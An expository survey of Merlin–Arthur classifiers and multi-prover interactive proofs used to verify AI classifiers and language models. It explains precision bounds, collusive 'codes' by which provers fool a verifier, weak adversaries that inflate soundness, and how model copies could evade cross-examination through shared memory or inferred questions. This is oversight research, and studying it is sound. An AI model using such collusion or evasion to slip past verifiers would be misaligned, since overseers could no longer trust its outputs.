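Merlin tries to minimize his loss, Morgana tries to maximize hers, and Arthur tries to minimize the weighted sum of the two. Suppose Arthur gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the part Merlin selects. On the part Morgana selects, he gives the correct class 0.1, "don't know" 0.6 and the wrong class 0.3. Merlin's loss is then 0.22 and Morgana's is 0.36. With γ = 2/3, Arthur's loss is 0.31.

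Arthur incurs no loss for answering "don't know" to Morgana but a large loss for giving Merlin the same answer. The weight γ sets how much resisting Morgana matters compared with learning from Merlin. At γ = 0, Morgana has no influence, and the game is the original one between a selector and a classifier.

### How Morgana breaks the code

Suppose Merlin and Arthur have agreed that Merlin will send the sea when a photograph shows a boat and the sky when it shows an island. Arthur then classifies every photograph correctly with Merlin. Morgana can reverse the code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat, so that Arthur answers "island", and the sea from a photograph of an island, so that he answers "boat". Arthur is then wrong every time.

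Arthur now receives sea from two sources: from Merlin when the photograph shows a boat, and from Morgana when it shows an island. If boats and islands are equally common, and Arthur responds to sea by giving "boat" a probability of p, these fragments contribute (1 − γ)(−log p) + γ(−log(1 − p)) to his loss. The sum is smallest at p = 1 − γ. With γ = 0 he still answers "boat" with certainty, so the code still works. With γ = 2/3 he gives "boat" a probability of only 1/3. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set γ above 1/2 so that Arthur is hard to fool, but they also ran a comparison at γ = 0, where Morgana doesn't affect his loss.

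The remaining 2/3 could go to "island" or to "don't know". If Arthur moved it to "island", Morgana could start sending sea from photographs of boats. "Don't know" is the only answer she cannot exploit, so Arthur learns to give it for both sea and sky.

Merlin's code now fails, and his loss rises. He can lower it by sending something that Morgana cannot copy, such as the hull of the boat. A photograph of an island contains no hull for her to send, so Arthur can answer "boat" to a hull without being fooled.

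### Precision and bits

The game should go this way, but a guarantee has to hold for a trained trio even when nobody knows how it was trained. It also needs a measure of how informative a feature is. The precision of a feature is the probability that a random input containing it has the class for which Merlin showed it. In the boat-and-island data, the feature "sea" has precision 1/2. Merlin's average precision is the mean, over random inputs, of the precision of the feature he picks for each input.

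Precision converts to information, measured in bits. With two equally common classes, a person who has seen nothing is uncertain by 1 bit. A feature with precision p leaves an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the class initially carries one bit of uncertainty, a feature with precision 0.9 leaves 0.47 bits and so supplies 0.53, while a feature with precision 1/2 supplies none. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average information in Merlin's features is at least the initial uncertainty minus the binary entropy H of his average precision.

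They call this quantity mutual information, but it measures what a feature reveals about inputs that contain it. Standard mutual information also averages over inputs without the feature. If a feature appears in 1% of inputs, all of one class, it provides 1 bit by their measure and about 0.01 bits by the standard one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol so that the selectors choose from a list of concepts instead of pixels. It restates the inequality with standard mutual information, and that version is false for rare features.

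Precision is hard to measure directly on complex data, because a fragment large enough to indicate the class will rarely appear in more than one input. One could train a generative model to fill in the rest of the image in many ways and count the classes, but this test can miss a faulty classifier. If every ship in the training data is on water, the model will paint water around any ship, and a classifier that recognises only water will pass. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate evaluator to predict the class from random subsets of the input. Because the selector has no part in this training, the two cannot learn a shared code. The result still depends on how well the evaluator has learned, and there is no bound on its error.

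### A guarantee for most of the data

The first theorem, Theorem 2.7, assumes a perfect Morgana. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's feature does not lead him to the right class, or if the input contains some feature that would lead him to the wrong one. For any strategy of Merlin's, let ε be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails when he responds as well as he can. Then one can remove a share ε of the data so that, in what remains, every feature Merlin picks has a precision of 1.

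The proof is by contradiction and considers only the inputs on which Arthur doesn't fail. Suppose that two of these inputs, x and y, have different classes, and that Merlin's feature for y also appears in x. Since Merlin succeeds on y, Arthur answers that feature with y's class. Morgana could then fool Arthur by sending the same feature from x, so Arthur would fail on x, which contradicts the choice of x.

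Merlin's precision on the whole dataset can fall below 1 − ε, as Wäldchen and colleagues show with an artificial dataset of 14 pictures. In class A, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six fruits. In class B, six pictures each show one fruit, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly.

This works on 12 of the 14 pictures. Merlin has no fish to send from the class A picture with six fruits, and Morgana can send a fruit from it to make Arthur answer B. The class B picture with six fish fails in the same way. The completeness and soundness errors are therefore both 1/7. Yet each fish appears in two pictures, one of each class, so its precision is 1/2 and it gives no information about the class. Removing the two six-object pictures leaves each fish only in class A, which raises its precision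 to 1, as the theorem guarantees.

### The full bound

Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far a dataset allows this trick. Take a set of features F, such as the six fish, and one feature z from it. Compare how often z appears among the inputs that contain something from F, in each class:

κ(z, F) = P(contains z, given something from F, in the other class) / P(contains z, given something from F, in Merlin's class)

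For a single fish, the numerator is 1, because the only class B picture with any fish has them all. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. A dataset's κ is based on the highest ratio among the features from F in each input of Merlin's class, averaged over the inputs that contain at least one such feature. κ is the largest value this average can take over all choices of F and the class. In the fish-and-fruit data, κ is 6.

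The second theorem, numbered 2.11, allows all three players to be imperfect. It uses five quantities:

- ε_c is the completeness error: how often Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, in whichever class is worse.
- ε_s is the soundness error: how often Morgana gets the wrong class from him, again in the worse class.
- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation.
- α is the relative success rate, which compares Morgana's strength with Merlin's. It is 1 if they are equally good at finding the features that Merlin relies on.
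- B is the class imbalance, the size of the commoner class divided by that of the rarer one.

Merlin's average precision is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B)

The guarantee comes from the set of features with which Merlin wins in class A. At least a share 1 − ε_c of class A inputs contain one of these features, since Merlin wins that often. If an input in class B contains one, Morgana could use it to fool Arthur, so with a perfect Morgana at most a share ε_s of class B inputs do. The set as a whole therefore indicates class A well. A single feature may be less precise than the set, and κ limits the difference. Dividing by α allows for inputs where an imperfect Morgana could have fooled Arthur but didn't.

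Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, the classes are equally common, and α is 1. If κ is 1, the precision is at least 0.95 − 0.02/0.97, or about 0.93, and the features provide at least 0.63 bits of information out of a possible 1. If κ is 10, the precision is at least 0.95 − 0.2/1.15, or about 0.78, and the guaranteed information falls to 0.23 bits. Once κ/α passes about 39, the lower bound on precision drops below 1/2 and no longer guarantees any information.

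In the fish-and-fruit data, the bound is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, which is below the true precision of 1/2. Setting κ to 1 would give 5/7, or about 0.71, which is too high. The precision can stay at 1/2 even when the error rates are much lower. With 999 kinds of fish and 999 kinds of fruit, both errors are 0.001 and the precision is still 1/2. In that case κ is 999 and the bound is 0.499, so the formula could not be improved much without a further assumption.

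Individual features can also be much less precise than the average. By a standard inequality, an average precision of 0.93 means that at least 65% of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.8 or more. For an average of 0.78, the same inequality gives no guarantee at the 0.8 level and guarantees only that at least 44% of selections reach 0.6.

Precision is harder to interpret when one class is more common than the other. If it is nine times as common, B is 9 and the guaranteed precision for κ = 10 falls only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74. But in such data even a feature that carries no information about the class has an average precision of 0.82, because most inputs belong to the common class. A guarantee of 0.74 therefore doesn't show that the features are informative.

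The error rates come from a finite test set, and the bound magnifies any uncertainty in them. Wäldchen and colleagues give a correction for this, which adds about 0.047 to both error rates with 1,000 test images per class and 95% confidence. In the example, the correction lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.93 to 0.83 for κ = 1, and from 0.78 to 0.48 for κ = 10. With 10,000 images per class, the guaranteed precision for κ = 10 is 0.66.

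The bound applies to precision on the data from which the test set was drawn. In one widely used image collection, water strongly predicts the label "boat", although water often appears without boats elsewhere. Merlin may therefore send the water as a feature, and the bound will correctly certify that it is informative for that collection. Wäldchen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an odd feature with certified precision points to where the dataset misrepresents the world.

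### Nobody can measure κ on real data

Calculating κ requires a search through every possible set of features, and the exact frequencies of most features are unknown. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the largest number of features in any one input, but this bound is too weak to help. If Merlin may send any square of a fixed size from a 28-by-28 image, the bound is several hundred, while the example above allows a κ of up to 39. If he may send any set of pixels, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the image, and κ itself can grow almost as fast. For example, an all-red image of ten pixels contains 252 sets of five red pixels. If each of these sets also appears alone in an image of the other class, κ is 252.

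In their experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are of moderate size. Turan and colleagues restate the bound for many classes by setting each class against all the others. They accept that neither κ nor α can generally be estimated from data. They treat the theorem as a reason for using completeness and soundness, and do not calculate the precision it guarantees for their own classifiers.

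The other remedies do not avoid the problem. In 12 of the 14 pictures in the fish-and-fruit data, a selector that shows the only fish leaves nothing for Yu and colleagues' third network to use.

Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, replies that a large κ may do little harm because it is hard to exploit. He considers a Merlin and an Arthur who cooperate to use the least informative features they can while keeping their completeness and soundness errors within set limits. He proves this task NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve every case.

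The proof converts a known hard problem into this one. The hard problem is to find the k points in a network that have the most lines among them. Wäldchen turns each point into an input outside the class, and each line into a pair of inputs in the class. For each pair, Merlin can show a clean feature, which appears nowhere else, or a misleading one, which also appears in the two outside inputs for the line's endpoints and so has a precision of 1/2. The limit on the soundness error lets Morgana fool Arthur on only k outside inputs, so to use misleading features as often as possible, Merlin must find the k points with the most lines among them.

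If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture also holds, even approximating the greatest possible deception is hard. With m possible features, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to come within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of it. This factor grows slowly and is only about 5.6 for a million features.

Wäldchen acknowledges the main weakness, that the result covers only the worst case. Training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people do it every day. He still concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative", which the proof doesn't establish. The hard cases are constructed to be hard, whereas the deceptive code in the fish-and-fruit data is about as simple as a code can be, and ordinary training could easily find it.

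A more practical reason for optimism is that Merlin and Arthur have to learn their code from training examples, and it then has to work on the test set. An intricate set of pixels that happens to exploit the training images probably won't work there. This argument doesn't rule out simple codes, and nobody has established whether photographs or medical records contain them.

### Morgana has to keep up with Merlin

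The relative success rate α is easier to influence than κ, because whoever tests the classifier chooses Morgana. α is the lower of two ratios, one for each class. Each ratio is Morgana's success rate on inputs from the other class divided by Merlin's success rate on inputs from the class itself, counting only inputs that contain at least one of the features with which Merlin wins in that class. Morgana only has to find features that Merlin also uses, about as often as he does, rather than every weakness in Arthur.

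For small tables of data, Morgana can try every selection of features. A census record with 14 entries has 3,432 possible selections of seven, which a computer can check in full. An exhaustive search finds a selection that fools Arthur whenever one exists, so α is at least 1. Theorem 2.7 then applies without any estimate of κ, though only to the reduced dataset.

For images, Morgana has to search. Suppose an input has 1,000 possible features and only one would fool Arthur. If Morgana tries 100 at random, she will find it about 10% of the time, so α may be as low as 0.1, which weakens the bound as much as a κ of 10 does. (The published formula for this case has its fraction upside down.) A tester can raise α by giving Morgana more search steps or more starting points than Merlin.

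Extra effort by Morgana may still fail if Merlin's task is easier than hers. Wäldchen and colleagues construct such a case. Every image in class A has k bright pixels on a black background, with values that add up to a fixed total. Every image in class B has many bright pixels, with the k pixels of some class A image hidden among them. Merlin sends all the bright pixels for class A and any k + 1 of them for class B. Arthur answers A if the values add up to the total, B if he counts k + 1 pixels, and "don't know" otherwise.

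Arthur always classifies correctly when Merlin picks the features. Each feature from class A also appears in an image of class B, so its precision is only 1/2. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a class B image that add up to the total, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. If she fails, the measured soundness error is zero and the classifier looks perfect, but α is close to zero and the true bound guarantees almost nothing. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, a purpose-built program could find the pixels quickly, but a Morgana trained by gradient descent might never learn to.

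Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data, and they argue that α should be large whenever Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. That is plausible when the same people build both and have no reason to make Morgana weak, but it is less safe to assume in the use they propose, where a company has to show that its hiring system does not discriminate. The auditor would take the system's past decisions as the correct classes, attack Arthur with a Morgana of their own, and then inspect Merlin's features for sex or race. The company, which built Merlin, may have used far more computing power on him than the auditor has for Morgana. A low soundness error in the audit could then mean either that the features are informative or that the auditor's search was too weak to find the code.

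## Merlin–Arthur classifiers in experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues ran a small version of the hiring scenario on a public table of US census records, with columns such as education, occupation and weekly working hours. Arthur had to tell men from women, as a company that wants to hire only men would. They tested whether Merlin could help him without showing the "sex" column.

### Hiding a forbidden feature

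Merlin could reveal one column per person. The researchers added a penalty of size β to his loss for revealing "sex". They also removed the columns "marital status" and "relationship", which often indicate a person's sex (for example, "husband"). They then varied β and γ, the weight in Arthur's loss on resisting Morgana.

| γ | β | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
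| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates, but Morgana can fool him |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Arthur's accuracy falls to 0.45 |

With γ = 0 and β = 3.5, Merlin used a code like the one with sea and sky. Everyone in the table has an entry for education and one for working hours, so Arthur could infer the sex from which column Merlin chose, and Morgana could reverse the code. With γ = 0.67 the code no longer worked, and Merlin showed "sex" again despite the penalty. He stopped showing it only when β rose to 10.

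Wäldchen and colleagues call an accuracy of 0.45 close to chance and conclude that the discrimination ended. The comparison with chance is misleading, because Arthur can also answer "don't know", which counts as a failure. At γ = 0.67, they kept only versions of Arthur that Morgana fooled at most 10% of the time. Whenever Merlin's column leads Arthur to the wrong sex, Morgana could show the same column, so Arthur should be wrong with Merlin on at most about 10% of people. He would then classify about 45% of people correctly, at most about 10% incorrectly, and answer "don't know" for the rest, so more than 80% of his definite answers would be right. The discrimination has not ended, though it is weaker and uses evidence that an observer can see.

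Common explanation methods, which score how much each input column matters to an ordinary network, did worse on a similar test. For each of six methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a network to predict sex while keeping the method's score for the "sex" column low. The networks were right about 98% of the time, and none of the methods strongly highlighted "sex". A network without access to that column reached only 75%, so the six networks must have been using it.

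### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

The census experiment shows that Morgana can break a code, but it doesn't test the precision bound. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained Arthur to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s using a limited number of pixels.

MNIST images are so simple that the same few pixels often appear in several of them, so the researchers could estimate precision directly. They took a fragment Merlin chose, searched for other images containing it, and counted how many had the same class. One fragment of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one fragment of a 2 appeared in 16, all of them 2s. These samples are small. A fragment with a precision of only 0.79 would still produce 13 matches out of 13 about 5% of the time, so the average over many fragments is more reliable than the estimate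 from any single one.

The experiments compared three main set-ups: search procedures (optimisers) for both Merlin and Morgana, neural networks for both, and a neural network for Merlin with an optimiser for Morgana.

The measured precision was always above the bound, and close to it when the fragments were large. The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. It was too pessimistic in the mixed set-up, because Merlin had to apply what he had learned from the training images, while Morgana could run a new search on each test image.

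Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence for their assumption that the asymmetric feature correlation κ and Morgana's relative strength α are moderate. The results suggest only that these Merlins did not exploit a high κ. MNIST could still have a high κ that none of them found. Where the bound was far below the measured precision, it would have stayed below even if κ had mattered considerably.

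With very small fragments, the bound drops sharply because Arthur tends to reject most images of one digit. For example, it may answer "don't know" to nearly all 9s while still recognising 6s. The bound uses the completeness error of the worse class. If this error is 0.9 and the soundness error is 0.02, the lower bound on precision is below zero even with κ and α at 1, although the fragments from the 6s may be excellent evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a term to Arthur's loss to keep completeness equal across classes.

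They also measured cheating directly, using five digits. Suppose the revealed pixels alone would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the digit, yet Arthur is wrong only 2% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a 2% error rate among five classes implies at most 0.18 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.82 bits must have come from Merlin's choice of pixels. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low on small fragments even though the pixels contained little information. With Morgana, and a soundness error below 5%, the measured cheating fell to zero and Arthur made more mistakes on small fragments.

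### Unstable training and weak adversaries

Training three players together is unstable, especially when fragments are small. No strategy is then both perfectly complete and perfectly sound, and the players drift between favouring completeness and favouring soundness. Over ten training runs, results varied widely for small fragments and much less for large ones. Setting γ above 1/2 helped. Giving each class its own selector network, shared by Merlin and Morgana, was meant to stabilise training but made it much less stable.

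Because the bound doesn't require an equilibrium, researchers can stop training whenever the error rates look good. In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version with the highest completeness among those with soundness of at least 0.9. Picking the best of many versions makes the error rates look slightly better than they are, unless researchers measure them again on new data.

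A more serious problem with using a neural network as Morgana is that her training diverges once Arthur resists all her attacks, because she has nothing useful to learn from. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable, she takes time to recover, and until then his measured soundness is too high. In these experiments her learning rate was also a hundredth of Merlin's. An optimiser avoids the problem by starting again on every image, so it can find a new weakness at once. It is therefore the safer choice for testing, even if a network was used in training.

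### Auditors with their own Morgana

The proposal that auditors attack a company's classifier with their own Morgana is most credible for data like the census table. Morgana can try every selection there, no matter how much computing power the company used for Merlin.

The auditor would need much lower error rates than those in the census experiment. When the researchers put "marital status" and "relationship" back into the table and kept the penalty at 10, Merlin mostly showed "relationship", and Arthur's accuracy was 71%. If the soundness error was the full 10% they allowed, the guaranteed precision is 0.71 − 0.1/0.81, or about 0.59, even with κ and α at 1. A precision that low guarantees almost no information about a person's sex (0.02 bits).

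The same run raises a legal question. "Relationship" does indicate sex, so the protocol worked as intended when it revealed this feature. Wäldchen and colleagues write that it is up to society to decide whether a company that relies on it is discriminating.

The company would also have to make its decisions with the audited Merlin and Arthur. If it used another system and trained the pair to imitate that system's decisions, the features would be enough to predict those decisions, but the other system could have reached them in a different way.

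### Concepts instead of pixels

The original design works poorly on photographs. Turan and colleagues trained a pixel version on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and Arthur classified only 15% of them correctly with Merlin's help. Their alternative, Neural Concept Verifier, first uses a pretrained model to describe each image as a list of concepts. For photographs, this model is CLIP, which scores how well an image matches each phrase in a fixed vocabulary. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur sees only the scores of the selected concepts.

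The experiments used CIFAR-100, ImageNet (1,000 categories) and COCOLogic, whose categories follow logical rules about which objects appear in an image. The first column of results gives completeness and the second gives soundness, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Pixel version | Concept version | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 76.0 |
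| COCOLogic | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 65.8 |

Completeness improves substantially. Soundness is harder to interpret because an Arthur who nearly always answers "don't know" is very sound, as the pixel version on CIFAR-100 illustrates.

The concept version's soundness also looks suspiciously high. On ImageNet, Arthur fails on 33% of images when Merlin selects the concepts, but Morgana fools him on only 0.06%. Morgana could always copy Merlin's selection, so either Arthur answers "don't know" on nearly all the images where he fails, or Morgana is missing attacks as simple as copying Merlin. A tester could find out which by having Morgana try Merlin's selection first.

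The original bound carries over only formally, by setting each class against all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, someone who hasn't seen an image can say it is not a coffee mug and be right 99.9% of the time. The bound therefore guarantees information about a single class only if it guarantees a precision above 99.9%. But the bound can't exceed the completeness for that class, and average completeness on ImageNet is 67%.

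CLIP's continuous scores cause a further difficulty. Two images share a feature only if all 32 selected scores match exactly, which almost never happens. Each feature then has a precision of 1 merely because it identifies a single image, which doesn't show whether the named concepts are good evidence. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that precision can't be estimated from such scores, and that the bound is easier to evaluate with a moderate number of discrete concepts.

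### Retrieved documents instead of images

Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to have a language model answer from documents. A search component finds relevant text, and the model receives it along with the question. But the model may still answer from memory or guess. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses Merlin–Arthur training to make the model rely on the text and answer "Reject" when the text isn't sufficient.

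The language model plays Arthur, and Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the retrieved text from it. A program masks one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Based on these changes, Merlin hides the sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur trains on the full text and both shortened versions. On Morgana's version, the right answer and "Reject" both count as correct.

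The clearest improvement was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. It has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary training gives a model no reason to abstain. After ordinary training, three small models avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's text only 24–28% of the time. Merlin–Arthur training raised this rate, called soundness, to 90–92% and slightly improved accuracy on the full text. On TriviaQA, another question set, soundness did not improve for any of the three models, and for one it fell from 92% to 85%.

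Deiseroth and colleagues also convert completeness and soundness into a score meant to be a lower bound on how much information the answer takes from the document. They calculate it only on questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full text, and they assume κ and α are about 1.

The original theorem does not support this score. Its proof takes inputs of two classes and uses a low soundness error to show that few inputs of one class contain the features Merlin shows for the other. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and all wrong answers as the other. But no question has a wrong answer as its true class, so the second class contains no inputs for the proof to count.

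A model that has memorised every answer and ignores the document would still get the maximum score of 1. It would answer correctly on both Merlin's and Morgana's text, so its completeness and soundness would both be perfect.

The published scores don't follow from the formula either. On TriviaQA, the smallest model has 99% completeness and 91% soundness with either kind of training. The formula gives about 0.55 in both cases, but the reported scores are 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.29 for Merlin–Arthur training.

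A later article by Parcalabescu, also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, closes the memorisation loophole by counting Arthur as sound only if he abstains on Morgana's text. High scores then show that the text affects whether he answers, but not that it affects what he answers, since a model could check that the key sentence is present and then answer from memory. Changing the key sentence so that it supports a different answer would test that better.

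A weak Morgana can only make the score too high, although Parcalabescu argues the opposite. Suppose the completeness error is 0.05 and a perfect Morgana would fool Arthur 20% of the time. The formula gives 0.23. If a weaker Morgana finds only half of these attacks, the measured soundness error is 10% and the score rises to 0.40. Masking one sentence at a time could miss attacks in this way. If two sentences contain the answer, hiding either one makes little difference, so Morgana may leave both in place. However, Parcalabescu reports that the selections agree closely with those from an exhaustive search.

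The training may be useful whatever the score means. Parcalabescu describes a test with 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline. The case file leaves 22 of them open. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained with Merlin and Morgana on different data, recognised 20 of these open questions, while the same model without that training recognised 11. Of four leading commercial models tested in August 2026, three recognised 16 and one recognised 6. With so few questions, the trained model's lead of four over the best commercial models could be chance.

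The Merlin–Arthur model gave only 5 wrong verdicts on the 100 questions, but it was too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15 wrong verdicts and was still the most accurate model overall, so the Merlin–Arthur model must have declined to answer at least 10 questions that the file settles.

### Correlation and cause

Morgana can expose a code between Merlin and Arthur, but not a misleading pattern that holds throughout the data, such as the water in photographs of boats. Parcalabescu considers photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and argues that Merlin and Morgana can teach Arthur to look at the animal because they can show him the animal and the background separately. The original game doesn't force this to happen, because Merlin can show grass for every cow, and Morgana has no photograph of a camel with grass in it.

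Turan and colleagues tested a similar situation with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In the training images, but not in the test images, an irrelevant property such as the colour grey was correlated with a particular class. With three classes, their classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% on images with the correlation to 94.2% on images without it. The accuracy of a classifier that used the same concepts without Merlin and Morgana fell less, from 98.7% to 95.0%. With seven classes, the Merlin–Arthur classifier had the smaller drop, 6.2 points compared with 7.4.

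Adding 105 training images without the shortcut, about 1% of the training set, clearly improved the three-class version. It reached 97.1% on the test images, compared with 94.8% for the classifier without Merlin and Morgana, probably because the added images give Morgana counterexamples to use against Arthur.

A pattern that holds everywhere still may not be causal. A prescription for insulin is strong evidence of diabetes in any hospital's records, so Merlin would be right to show it, but cancelling the prescription would not cure the patient. Learning what would happen if someone changed a feature requires an experiment or assumptions about how the data were generated.

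## Several provers: cross-examination and competition

In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, Arthur receives part of the image from either Merlin or Morgana and has to decide from that part alone. A verifier that can question two provers about the same claim can also catch a lie by comparing their answers. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compared the provers to two suspects with a joint alibi who are questioned in separate rooms. The suspects can agree on everything beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they cannot exchange messages or find out what the other is asked.

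A single prover hears every question, so it can make each new lie fit the earlier ones. Two provers that can't communicate don't hear each other's questions, so the only safe way to keep their answers consistent is to follow a script they agreed on in advance. The verifier can then check a few passages of the script without reading the rest, even if the whole script would be exponentially long. This accounts for the extra power in the result MIP = NEXP. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that having more than two provers adds no further power.

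### The three-colouring game

A graph is three-colourable if each point can be given one of three colours so that no line, or edge, joins two points of the same colour. Suppose two provers claim that a graph is three-colourable. In each round, the verifier picks an edge at random and asks one prover (the edge prover) for the colours at both ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks the other prover (the point prover) for its colour. The verifier accepts if the edge prover's two colours differ and the point prover's answer matches the edge prover's colour for that point.

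If a valid colouring exists, the provers can agree on one beforehand and pass every time. Suppose the graph is not three-colourable. The point prover hears only the name of a point, so its plan assigns a fixed colour to each point and must give both ends of some edge the same colour. If the graph has m edges, the verifier picks such an edge with probability at least 1/m. The edge prover must then either give both ends the same colour, which fails at once, or disagree with the point prover about at least one end. The verifier asks the point prover about that end with probability 1/2, so it catches the cheaters with probability at least 1/(2m) per round. Choosing between several plans at random does not help, since the bound holds for each plan.

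The complete graph on four points has an edge between every pair of points, six in all. With only three colours, at least two of the points must share a colour. The cheaters' best strategy is to colour point 1 red, point 2 green, and points 3 and 4 blue, so that only the edge 3–4 joins points of the same colour. The verifier catches them in 1 round out of 12 on average, so their chance of passing 60 rounds is (11/12)⁶⁰, or about 0.5%.

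A single prover who sees both questions can always pass, on any graph, without having a colouring. It names any two different colours for the ends of the edge, then repeats the colour it gave for whichever end the verifier asks about.

In this simple form the game saves the verifier no work, because the number of rounds grows with the number of edges and reading a whole colouring would be quicker. The saving comes from the PCP theorem, a 1990s result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. It turns any claim in NP into a list of constraints such that, if the claim is false, every set of answers violates at least a fixed share of them. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) describes the same two-question test for such lists. If every set of answers to a false claim violates at least 10% of the constraints, the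 verifier catches cheaters at least 5% of the time in each round. After 100 rounds they have at most about a 0.6% chance of passing, however large the original claim was.

### A training game with two provers

Hammond and Adam-Day's mnip game is nip with a second prover that has its own private channel. Both provers have the same loss as the prover in nip, so both gain when the verifier accepts. They may agree in advance on a joint strategy and a shared source of random numbers, and soundness must hold against every pair of provers.

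Their Theorem 11 extends Theorem 8 to this game, except that the valid two-prover systems are the approximate correlated Stackelberg equilibria. The tolerances follow the same formula, so they are just as loose.

The equilibrium has to be "correlated" because the provers agree in advance, whereas players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium make their random choices independently. Suppose two honest provers want to swap the names of the colours at random in each round, so that the verifier never learns the colouring itself. Their answers will often clash if each chooses its own swap, so they use a shared random number to choose the same swap every time.

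Joint planning matters for soundness too. Suppose the provers falsely claim that the complete graph on four points is three-colourable, and both plan to make points 1 and 2 red and points 3 and 4 green. Edges 1–2 and 3–4 then join points of the same colour, and the verifier catches the provers in 1/6 of rounds. Neither prover can lower this rate by changing only its own plan, because its answers would clash with the other's at least as often as before. But if both switch to the plan with three colours, the rate falls to 1/12. Testing the verifier by retraining one prover at a time could miss this and underestimate the soundness error.

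The usual definition of a correlated equilibrium would not rule out the worse plan either, since it too considers only changes by one player at a time. Hammond and Adam-Day rely on a stronger condition in their proof. They treat the pair of provers as a single player who chooses both plans together, because the provers have the same loss.

### Questioning copies of one model

Two copies of the same model can serve as provers even if they give the same false answers, because the bound of 1/(2m) holds against any strategy they coordinate in advance. The bound no longer holds if one copy has access to the questions the verifier asked the other, for example through a shared memory, a common log file or a conversation history that contains both sets of questions.

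The questions can also give information away. In the colouring game, the point prover can infer that the verifier chose one of the edges at that point, and the bound accounts for this. No such calculation exists for a verifier that is a language model and writes its own questions. If it asks one copy why line 40 of a program is safe and then asks the other about the same line, the second copy can guess what the verifier is comparing.

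A more basic limit is that agreement is evidence only if a false claim forces the provers to contradict each other somewhere. Three-colouring has this property because no consistent set of answers exists when the claim is false. But if a verifier only asks two copies whether a program is safe, both can wrongly say yes for the same reason, without any contradiction. Cross-examination works on such a task only if someone breaks the claim into questions for which every consistent set of wrong answers fails some check.

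Experiments of this kind with language models are scarce. Hammond and Adam-Day's code task comes closest, with two GPT-4o provers and a smaller model as the verifier. Accuracy improved on average by about as much as with one prover, although mnip had the fewest programs that the verifier always got wrong. These figures do not show whether the verifier caught lies by comparing answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies to language models a method called peer prediction, originally for getting honest answers from crowds of people. It is based on the idea that truthful and informative answers are more useful for predicting what others will answer. The method compares models' answers but does not cross-examine isolated copies.

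### One model and a saved state

The verifier may not need a second copy of the model. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that whoever runs a model can save its state, ask a question, restore the state and ask something else. The restored model has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adapt its new answer to that question.

In the colouring game, restoring the model's saved state works better than using a second prover. After the model makes its claim, the verifier saves the model's state, picks an edge and asks for the colour at one end. It then restores the state and asks for the colour at the other end. If the saved state includes the model's source of randomness, the answer for each point is fixed, and the verifier catches a cheater whenever it picks a bad edge, which happens with probability at least 1/m. This is twice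 the figure for two provers, so about 30 rounds on the four-point graph give the same assurance as 60 rounds with two provers.

Guan and colleagues use rewinding to check long computations that consult a black box, such as human judgement. The computation must be robust, meaning its result would stay the same if up to a share ε of the black box's answers changed. The prover fixes a record of the whole computation, including those answers, and protects it with an error-correcting code. The verifier reads a few places in the record, restoring the prover to its earlier state before each read, and puts a random sample of the recorded questions to the real black box. A false result requires more than a share ε of the recorded answers to be wrong. If ε is 10%, a sample of 18 would miss all the wrong answers at most about 15% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers the error further.

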